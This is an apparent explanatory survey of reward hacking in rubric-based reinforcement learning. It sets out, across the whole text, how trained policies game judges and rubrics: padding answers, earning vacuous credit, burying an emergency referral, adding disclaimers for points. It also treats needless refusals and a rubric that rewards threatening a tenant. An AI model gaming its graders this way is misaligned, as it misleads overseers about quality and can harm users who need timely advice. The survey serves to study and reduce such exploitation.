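When a policy trains for a long time against a fixed reward model, its responses usually improve for a while and then get worse, even though the reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this pattern, known as over-optimization, with a separate "gold" reward model. The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the policy learned to raise its score from the reward model it was trained against. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern and the habits it produces, such as redundancy and excessive caution. The paper's reward model turns each response into a compact numerical representation. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the representations of responses that exploited the reward lay far from those of the instruction-tuned model's responses. A developer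 can track the share of such outliers and stop training when it rises.

A rubric is also an imperfect measure of quality, and training on one can produce the same curve. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's responses to prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

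The reward in this experiment came from a judge, a list of criteria and a weighted sum, and a policy can exploit weaknesses in any of them.

### Credit for content that isn't there

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* isolates the judge's errors by having different judges grade the same responses with the same rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, with rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the responses, but its grades did not affect the reward. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% in each domain.

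Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members mark it as failed.

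| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly earned points were for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. This share may have risen partly because real improvements ran out, which left more random errors among the new points. But the policy's HealthBench score also fell, losing a quarter of its gain between its peak at step 200 and step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

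The researchers used GPT-5.4 to explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, then grouped the explanations. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted a claim without the reason or qualifier that the criterion required. In the remaining 29%, the judge gave credit for a related concept or for merely addressing the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Better rubrics could prevent some of these errors, since a criterion with several parts breaks the rule that each criterion should be atomic. Rewording is less likely to help when the judge reads an unstated claim into the response.

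Fan and Yoon tested whether a judge's verdict depends on the content a criterion requires. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 training responses that had earned credit, deleting everything that satisfied one criterion but keeping any generic statements. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead. The table shows how many credited criteria kept their credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
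|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit. The test relies on GPT-5.5 to delete all the relevant content, but incomplete deletion could explain these figures only if GPT-5.5 had failed in most cases.

Vacuous credit can make training reinforce a response that it would otherwise discourage. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.2 of the second response's reward is credit for advice it never gave. The mean is 0.65, so GRPO makes the second response more likely. Without that credit, it would earn 0.5, the lowest in the group, and GRPO would make it less likely.

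The exploitation rates above show that a stronger judge greatly reduces exploitation, but it is expensive. Yang and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they used Sonnet only for periodic checks.

Developers can also limit the damage by stopping training early, if they know when to stop. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy is given the rubric and writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then compare the probability the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. In all four runs, this narrowing closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of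 the score's peak. The weak judge's reward did not show when to stop, since it was still at or near its maximum when training ended.

Fan and Yoon instead change how the judge gives credit. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the response contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports that content, and only the lowest score counts. For instance, a response that gives the wrong sample size contains the required content but doesn't satisfy the criterion. Without these checks, scores fell by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 on MMOral-OPG, a test about dental X-rays.

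Fan and Yoon's method also revises criteria and weights during training. It changed 45% of the HealthBench criteria at least once and made the average criterion about five words longer. Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the scores by 3.17 and 4.40 points. The benefit doesn't seem to come from the finished rubric, because a new copy of the model trained on it from the start scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.02 for the full method and 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that revisions help because they match the errors the policy is making at the time.

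Checking the revisions adds work throughout training. One of the baselines, a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, scored 13.28 on the same test. Each result comes from a single training run, so a difference this small could be chance, but changing the algorithm may raise this score as much as the work on the rubric does.

### What the rubric leaves out

A policy can also score well with an accurate judge and still get worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares the model's responses before and after the medical training run with the strong judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging without it.

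| Dimension | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

In another comparison, covering all four runs, a stronger judge reduced this damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

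The researchers suspect that the rubrics mostly reward additions. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was on checking that claims are true or that something is absent. It's easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could ramble or mislead. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with more criteria about what to avoid.

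The reversal doesn't occur in every domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison in four domains, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna as judges without rubrics. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs respectively. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained one. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%, so a judge without a rubric is not a neutral standard.

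In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find a rubric's omissions before training starts. In one of their examples, a rubric for the question "What is the capital of France?" checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

RubricArmor searches for responses that exploit a rubric. An attacker model writes a response meant to pass every criterion but fail the task in some important way, and describes the defect. If a judge using the rubric gives the response full marks, a quality judge without access to the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious. If so, a repair model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three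 in a row without an accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses with known preferences. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better response 70.1% of the time, and repaired ones 77.1%. Most of this gain depended on the attacker writing out a flawed response. When it only described possible defects, which amounts to asking a model to criticize its own rubric, accuracy was 71.7%. The repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria, and on one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 items.

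When three policies were trained on 2,000 WildChat prompts, the repaired rubrics produced the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with repaired rubrics and to 30.2% with unrepaired ones. But *Rubric Armor* gives only indirect evidence about exploitation. It infers that exploitation decreased because the gains remain after correcting for length and style and carry over to HealthBench-Hard. It does not track whether the training judge and a stronger judge increasingly disagree.

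The method needs many model calls for each rubric, but developers make these calls only once, and the process ends before the last round for more than half of the prompts. The same language model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it can't detect may remain after every round.

*Chasing the Tail* (2026) deals with rubrics that are too coarse to rank very good responses. When such responses nearly tie, GRPO can reinforce noise from the judge. The method therefore refines the criteria based on what distinguishes one very good response from another.

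*Rubric Armor* tests this method as a baseline. The method's rubrics picked the better response 74.0% of the time, second only to RubricArmor's. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 12.3 points, slightly more than RubricArmor did, but it raised the length-corrected win rate by only 3.0 points. Much of the 12.3-point gain may therefore come from longer answers. A competing team ran these experiments, and other settings might suit the method better.

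### Easy points in place of the essential one

In the earlier example about the sky, a false explanation outscored a true one because it met the easier requirements. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* studies the effect of training a policy on such summed scores, using Qwen3-4B and medical rubrics. It measures the result in two ways. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on about the main decision in a case, such as whether the response clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

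Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The policy's responses became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. In another case, the policy wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call 911.

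The researchers explain why optimization would favour such answers. Under a weighted sum, two criteria of equal weight earn the same reward, however hard they are to satisfy. A reminder to drink water takes almost no skill, because the model learned to write such advice in pretraining. Deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance takes clinical reasoning that the model often gets wrong. The reward therefore gives no incentive to improve the decision while easier points remain. GRPO probably adds to the problem, because it can reinforce only what appears in the sampled responses, and easy advice appears in many of them. The argument is about what the reward favours and doesn't prove that training must produce such answers.

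It makes a prediction that the researchers tested without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed under three rules. The first was the weighted sum. The second kept the exact wording of the criteria but gave credit for a group only when an answer met every criterion in it. The third was ProRubric, described earlier, which also rewrites each group and adds a failure clause.

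| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed each reward by about one point, so differences of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer that dropped its most important advice but named one more item could still score about six points higher. Grouping removed the reward for naming items, and the failure clauses heavily penalized the needless test. But none of the rules heavily penalized dropping the most important advice. Even under ProRubric, an answer that did so lost 2.2 points, no more than an answer gains by naming an item.

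The results after training fit this picture. All the rewards in the next table used the same medical data, with three training runs each.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
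| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made responses 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Changing the weights didn't help either, and a KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning much. Changing the aggregation did help. In medicine, the simplest alternative, one overall score for the whole list, worked as well as ProRubric and needs no grouping. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the rules that kept the original wording.

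ProRubric's groups require one round of generation per prompt before training. The researchers didn't measure the resources needed to judge them. On ResearchQA, where users want broad answers, the method scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for the weighted sum.

All of these policies remained far less appropriate than the untrained model. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost. It still adds up scores across groups, so a response can gain by covering more groups. The policy trained with it averaged 9,800 characters per answer, compared with the untrained model's 3,000. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents aggregation as an alternative to the earlier explanation that rubrics omit important faults. Its figures are consistent with both explanations, since more than 60% of the loss remained after the aggregation changed. Judge errors also contributed. After training,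 a judge from the same family as the training judge passed nearly half of the physicians' criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not, up from about a quarter before.

### Scores that don't carry over to new prompts

A policy may also learn habits that satisfy its training rubrics but do little to improve its answers to other prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute this to criteria that recur across a training set, such as "well-organized" or "uses clear language". If opening every answer with a list satisfies one of these criteria, the policy earns reward for doing so throughout training, on every prompt whose rubric includes that criterion.

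The decline was largest in the science run. On ResearchQA prompts that weren't in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, its responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. The training judge's score on the full training rubrics still averaged 94.8% over the last 200 steps.

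Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias would shift the whole curve but could not bend it downward. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy does. Their design also can't fully separate poor transfer from judge error, because the stronger judge graded only the new prompts. GPT-4o-mini was also far too generous on those prompts, so some of the decline may not come from their being new.

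Rubric Dropout is meant to reduce rubric exploitation by ignoring a new random share $f$ of each rubric's criteria at every training step. A habit that satisfies only one criterion then earns credit only at steps that keep that criterion. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

On average, dropout multiplies a response's lead over its group by $1-f$, which makes no difference once GRPO has standardized the rewards. The effect comes from the noise it adds, whose variance is

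$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 2 points and $f$ is 0.5, so that both leads shrink to 1 on average. If the first owes its lead to a single criterion with a weight of 4 and $\delta_k = 0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the lead itself. If the second owes its lead to four criteria with a weight of 1 and the same $\delta_k$, the standard deviation is 0.5. Training thus gets a steadier signal from responses that are better in several respects. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as an established mechanism.

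The next table gives the stronger judge's average score on new prompts over steps 400 to 600.

| Model | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout needs no extra judge calls and barely changed the training reward, but it only slows the decline. The 8-billion-parameter science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without. Stopping training at the right time would have helped more, since the model without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average for the best dropout run. Dropout is most useful to a developer who has no reliable sign of when to stop. Too much dropout does harm, and at 60%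 the medical score fell slightly below the score without it.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states a requirement three times and the method drops each copy with probability 0.5, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. This further raised scores from the stronger judge for every model size in both domains. POW3R, described earlier, gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ. It scored 27.0 on the medical test, below the 28.2 for unmodified training. It may concentrate the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

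A separate test of dropout gave mixed results. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, randomly dropped criteria while training Qwen3-4B to write fiction. On one benchmark, the trained model's win rate against the untrained model rose from 57.5% without dropout to 65.7% with it. On another, it fell from 61.1% to 55.4%.

### Are tailored rubrics easier to exploit than fixed criteria?

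Each of these experiments starts with one kind of reward and tests ways to make it harder to exploit. None measures exploitation under both a fixed rubric and instruction-specific ones.

Models can exploit explicit fixed criteria. Motwani and colleagues trained models to write stories, rewarding one fixed criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on the chosen criterion improved throughout the 200 training steps, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. They therefore introduce the criteria of a fixed rubric one by one and give the newest criterion half of the total weight, so that the target changes before the model can exploit it for long.

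They also used this method on HealthBench, in their closest experiment to a direct comparison. They wrote 13 general criteria based on HealthBench's rubrics and compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B. The table shows the reported improvement over the untrained model on all of HealthBench and on the subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated. The method in the first row appears to use all 13 criteria from the start.

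| Reward | All of HealthBench | Validated subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria, all at once | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Instance-specific rubrics | +13.52% | +10.52% |
| Fixed criteria, added one by one | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| Fixed criteria, added one by one, with responses compared in pairs | +14.60% | +25.38% |

Tailored rubrics did better than a fixed rubric used in the ordinary way. When the fixed criteria were added gradually, however, this advantage disappeared on the full benchmark and reversed on the validated subset. The order and timing of the criteria may therefore matter as much as whether they fit the instruction, but the experiment didn't test adding the tailored criteria gradually. It also doesn't show which reward the policy exploited more, because a low final score could also mean that the policy learned little. The version with paired comparisons requires many judgments, since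 eight responses form 28 pairs and the judge compares each pair on every active criterion.

There are reasons to expect either fixed or instruction-specific criteria to be easier to exploit. If Yang, Guo and colleagues are right about recurring criteria, fixed ones should be easier, because a shortcut that satisfies a fixed criterion works on every prompt. A trick for satisfying an instruction-specific criterion such as "exactly four lines" doesn't help with a question about income tax. In their experiment, dropout helped most on criteria about substance, such as comparisons and limitations in science, which suggests that generic shortcuts had displaced this content.

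Instruction-specific criteria tend to name concrete things, so a policy can learn to mention as many relevant things as possible without knowing which ones the rubric contains. This strategy works on almost any rubric that mainly rewards content, especially if the judge gives credit for mentioning the right topic without making the right claim. The judge's weaknesses stay the same even though the criteria change with every prompt.

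## Which criteria should stay fixed, and how can they be combined with tailored ones?

Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will scare a former tenant into dropping a complaint. A rubric drawn from this request might check whether the letter names a specific consequence, makes a credible threat and has an unsettling tone. These criteria follow from the instruction and are easy to judge, so the rubric meets the usual standards for a good one, but it also trains the policy to intimidate people. The letter affects the tenant, but the tenant didn't write the instruction, and nothing in it calls for a criterion that protects the tenant's interests.

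In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues distinguish criteria grounded in the task, which apply only to that task, from criteria grounded in principles or professional norms that people set beforehand. A criterion about harm to the tenant would be grounded in principles. A model writing the rubric might add such a criterion unprompted, but the checklist method discourages this because its "natural" checklists include only what the instruction implies.

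### How checklists score on safety

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives some evidence of the problem. Viswanathan and colleagues removed toxic conversations from WildChat before training, so their policy should have seen few requests like the landlord's. But they tested the checklist reward on RewardBench's safety category, where it scored the right response higher in 71.4% of pairs, compared with 93.0% for the reward model Skywork and 90.5% for the reward model ArmoRM. Checklists trailed Skywork by less than ten points on reasoning and on the harder chat pairs, but by more than twenty on safety.

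The researchers write that their method "is not designed as a substitute for safety alignment". Their figure describes the reward rather than the trained policy, and none of their five benchmarks measures compliance with harmful requests, so it's unclear whether checklist training made the policy less safe. The weakness fits an earlier result from Lu and colleagues, whose reward model became less accurate on safety pairs when they made it follow the prompt more closely.

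### Harm also depends on the request

A fixed rule against threats would stop a landlord who asks for a threat, but it might also stop a novelist who needs a blackmail note for a story. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such mistakes to the data used in safety training. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and a model trained to refuse them learns to associate that wording with refusal too. As *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes, researchers measure needless refusals with benchmarks such as XSTest, which includes the question "How can I kill a Python process?"

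A simple reward doesn't have to cause needless refusals. *AlphaAlign* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals, using only a safe or unsafe label for each prompt. However, the method depends on someone having already distinguished the safe requests from the unsafe ones.

Safety criteria can also be tailored. For instance, the HealthBench criteria on sending users to emergency care matter a lot for a parent whose baby has a fever but very little for someone asking about vitamins. So a developer could require every rubric to cover safety but let the wording of the safety items vary.

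### Safety rubrics for individual tasks

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on agents, which are models that act through tools such as web search or file deletion. GPT-5.1 created 2,353 tasks (2,000 harmful, 235 ambiguous and 118 benign) and wrote a rubric for each under four fixed headings: safe choice of tools, safe inputs to those tools, a safe final response, and helpfulness. Most criteria fill in a template, such as a check that the agent called a particular tool. Code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a judge decides.

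The researchers compared these rubrics with two simpler rewards. One was a fixed rule that rewarded the agent on harmful tasks only for refusing without using any tool. On ambiguous tasks, the agent had to use tools, and only safe ones, while on benign tasks it had to use at least one tool. The other was a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from a guard model, a language model trained to detect unsafe content. In the table, the first five columns of numbers measure risk, so lower is better, and the last measures ordinary tool use.

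| Reward for Qwen3-8B | Agent-SafetyBench | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | AgentSecurityBench | Average risk | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.1 | 5.5 | 52.9 | 91.3 | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| Fixed rule | 29.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| Guard model | 31.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 67.0 | 26.0 | 79.2 |
| Task-specific rubrics | 16.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 47.3 | 15.9 | 79.5 |

The fixed rule did as well as the rubrics on AgentHarm, which contains openly malicious requests. The rubrics' advantage came mostly from Agent-SafetyBench, which covers ten ways an agent can fail, and AgentSecurityBench, which tests agents under attack. In one published example, a user asks the agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most of the models trained in other ways deleted files, while the model trained on rubrics asked for confirmation. A rule that allows only refusal or tool use cannot reward asking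 for confirmation.

The advantage was much smaller for Qwen3-14B, whose average risk was 24.8 with rubrics and 26.4 with the fixed rule. With a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rubrics reduced the average risk from 37.1 to 28.2, while both simpler rewards produced models that could no longer use tools. The rubrics were much more detailed than either simpler reward. Loye and colleagues did not test a detailed rubric shared by all tasks, so their results don't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of detail.

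They did test whether the weights of the four headings should vary by task. Fixed weights worked about as well as weights that GPT-5.1 chose for each task. The models trained with fixed weights were 0.1 to 3.0 points safer, and their tool-use scores differed by at most one point. At least for these agents, a developer could tailor the criteria and still use the same weighting of safety against helpfulness for all tasks.

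### One item in every rubric

The simplest way to combine fixed and tailored criteria is to add the same item to every rubric. Viswanathan and colleagues did this after early versions of their policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. An overview of a travel plan can satisfy several checklist items by mentioning the budget, the hotels and the day trips without providing a plan. Their "universal requirement" is that a response should directly address the request, leave out unnecessary material, and match the context in tone. This item combines two criteria, which breaks their own rule that items should be atomic, and they report no experiment measuring its effect.

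This requirement protects against a way of exploiting checklists, but it doesn't protect against harm. The landlord's threatening letter would probably satisfy it because the letter is direct and has the tone he wanted, while a refusal might fail.

A universal item about harm would be more relevant, but its influence depends on the rest of the rubric. Suppose the universal item has the maximum weight of 100 and the landlord's rubric has five other items with a weight of 90 each. The universal item is then worth 100 of 550 points, or 18%. A frightening letter that fails only the universal item earns 0.82, and a refusal that passes only that item earns 0.18. If the rubric had twenty other items with a weight of 90 instead of five, the universal item would be worth 5%.

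The universal item would need a weight above 450 for the refusal to win. A weight that large has no effect on training when all the responses to a harmless request pass, but judges often give graded scores. With a weight of 500, ten extra points out of 100 for harmlessness would be worth 50 points, more than half the value of satisfying one of the user's requirements. A policy could gain those ten points by adding disclaimers to harmless answers.

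### Gates

A gate removes the trade-off. If $T$ is the tailored rubric's score, between 0 and 1, a simple gate sets

$$r = \begin{cases} T & \text{if the response passes the safety check,} \\ -1 & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

A refusal that meets none of the landlord's criteria now scores 0 and the most frightening letter scores −1, so the refusal ranks higher under any combination of tailored criteria.

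The gate makes the reward depend heavily on one verdict from the judge. If the judge misses a threat, the letter keeps its full score. If the judge mistakes a blackmail note in a novel for a real one, a good response gets the lowest possible reward, and the policy learns to avoid such scenes.

With GRPO, a gate can also weaken the effect of the tailored criteria. Three safe responses with rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. If a fourth response fails the gate and receives −1, the advantages of the other three become 0.44, 0.57 and 0.71. Training now encourages all three, with much smaller differences between them. The policy learns mainly to avoid the failure, which may be the right priority, but it learns less about what the user wanted.

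Some rewards with gates still let other criteria compensate for a violation. In *RUBAS*, some criteria are non-negotiable, but a response that breaks one receives a penalty score only under that criterion's heading. If the four headings have equal weight, a response that scores −1 under one and 1 under each of the others still earns 0.5.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, use gates in a reward made entirely of fixed criteria. They take helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as their principles and have language models break them down into 167 questions in 40 groups. The same questions apply to every prompt, although the judge can skip irrelevant ones. Of these, 42 are yes/no gates and the rest ask for a grade from A to F. If a response fails any gate in a group, the group scores −1. Otherwise the group takes its lowest grade, where A counts as 1 and F as −1. Averaging the groups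 under each principle gives scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which combine into

$$r = \min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\; \frac{s_{\text{helpful}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right).$$

The reward can therefore never exceed the harmlessness score. Dineen and colleagues say that a single safety violation caps the total, but averaging the group scores weakens this protection. Suppose ten groups of harmlessness questions are relevant to the landlord's letter, and it fails a gate in one but gets an A in the other nine. Its harmlessness score is 0.8, and so is its reward if it is perfectly helpful and honest. A refusal that scores 1 for honesty and harmlessness but −1 for helpfulness gets only 0.33. If the cap were the lowest group score instead of the average, the letter's reward would be −1.

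Their policy writes a draft, a critique and a revision, and the formula scores the draft ($R_1$) and the revision ($R_2$) separately. When the revision is better, the reward for training is

$$R_1 + R_2 + 10\,(R_2 - R_1) = 11R_2 - 9R_1.$$

A harmful draft with a score of −1 followed by a perfect revision receives a reward of 20, compared with 2 for a perfect draft and a perfect revision. The researchers found that harmful drafts persisted after 100 training steps and expect longer training to improve them. Longer training may not help, because under the formula a worse draft raises the reward whenever the revision stays the same.

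The results for the final answers, however, are good. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to comply with harmful requests, and trained it on 1,600 such requests. They compared it with two models trained by DPO to prefer the answers of the ordinary, safety-trained Llama. The two right-hand columns give the share of unsafe answers.

| Training | Needless refusals | Standard safety tests | HarmBench attacks |
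|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 100 steps | 4.8% | 34.9% | 67.3% |
| DPO, 800 steps | 6.5% | 18.4% | 43.0% |
| QA-LIGN, 100 steps | 0.7% | 18.7% | 51.8% |

QA-LIGN matched the longer DPO run on standard tests with an eighth of the training steps, and it refused fewer harmless requests. The refusal test had only 200 prompts, of which QA-LIGN refused about 1 and the DPO models refused 10 to 13. The DPO models may also have learned needless refusals from the safety-trained Llama, which refused 18.7% of the harmless prompts in one half of the test. Still, the experiment is evidence that fixed criteria need not lead to blanket refusal when they are detailed and include helpfulness.

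Dineen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed questions can miss a harm that nobody thought to ask about. They also argue that it would be hard for a policy to fool 167 checks at once. But one model answers all 167 questions, and the previous section showed that a policy can exploit the same weakness in a judge across many criteria.

### A separate reward for safety

Developers can keep safety out of the rubric and reward it separately. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI before instruction-specific rubrics became common. They objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge too much discretion. They wanted to specify which requests a deployed chatbot should refuse and how.

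Their method starts with a written policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each category one of three types of response. A request for criminal advice may call for a hard refusal, with a brief apology and no lecture. A request for self-harm methods calls for a soft refusal that acknowledges the user's emotional state. If a user wants help classifying a hateful message, the assistant should comply.

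Each response type has its own rules. An apology and a statement of inability to help are right in a hard refusal and wrong when the assistant should comply. The rules are thus partly tailored, since they depend on the category of the request but not on its details. A grader model estimates the probability that each of about twenty statements is true of a response, such as "contains judgmental language". With $\phi_i$ for these estimates and related features, the total reward is

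$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

Mu and colleagues fit the weights to examples instead of choosing them by hand. For a request that deserves a hard refusal, a model writes one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the forbidden content. Whenever response $a$ should rank above response $b$, the loss is

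$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,a)\big),$$

which is zero only if $a$ leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model prefers bomb instructions to a refusal by three points, the safety rules must favour the refusal by at least four. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The researchers compared this reward with helpfulness training alone and with a reward model that also learned from human rankings of safety-related responses. Team members judged the responses without knowing which model had written each one.

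| Training | No forbidden content | No needless refusal | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety rankings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With safety rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score combines the first two columns with equal weight. By this measure, helpfulness training alone beats human safety rankings, although it lets some forbidden content through. A developer worried about weapons would probably choose the human rankings, which let none through in this test, and accept more needless refusals. The rules therefore offer a better balance for many purposes, but the human rankings reduce harmful answers more.

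The human data also had problems. The first policy trained on it refused every test request that it should have answered, because the annotators' rankings for safe requests included too few badly rated refusals. Some annotators also favoured responses that gave an American suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. Developers often have to collect new rankings to correct such faults, whereas they can correct a rule by rewriting it.

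The rules rely on a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest judged 43.8%. Policies trained with smaller graders were about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

A tailored rubric's score could replace $R_{\text{helpful}}$, though Mu and colleagues didn't try this. One advantage is that a rubric score between 0 and 1 can't offset a safety penalty larger than 1, so the sum would rank responses as a gate does. An ordinary reward model's score has no such maximum, so an unusually appealing harmful response might still outscore a refusal.

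### General principles for the rubric's author

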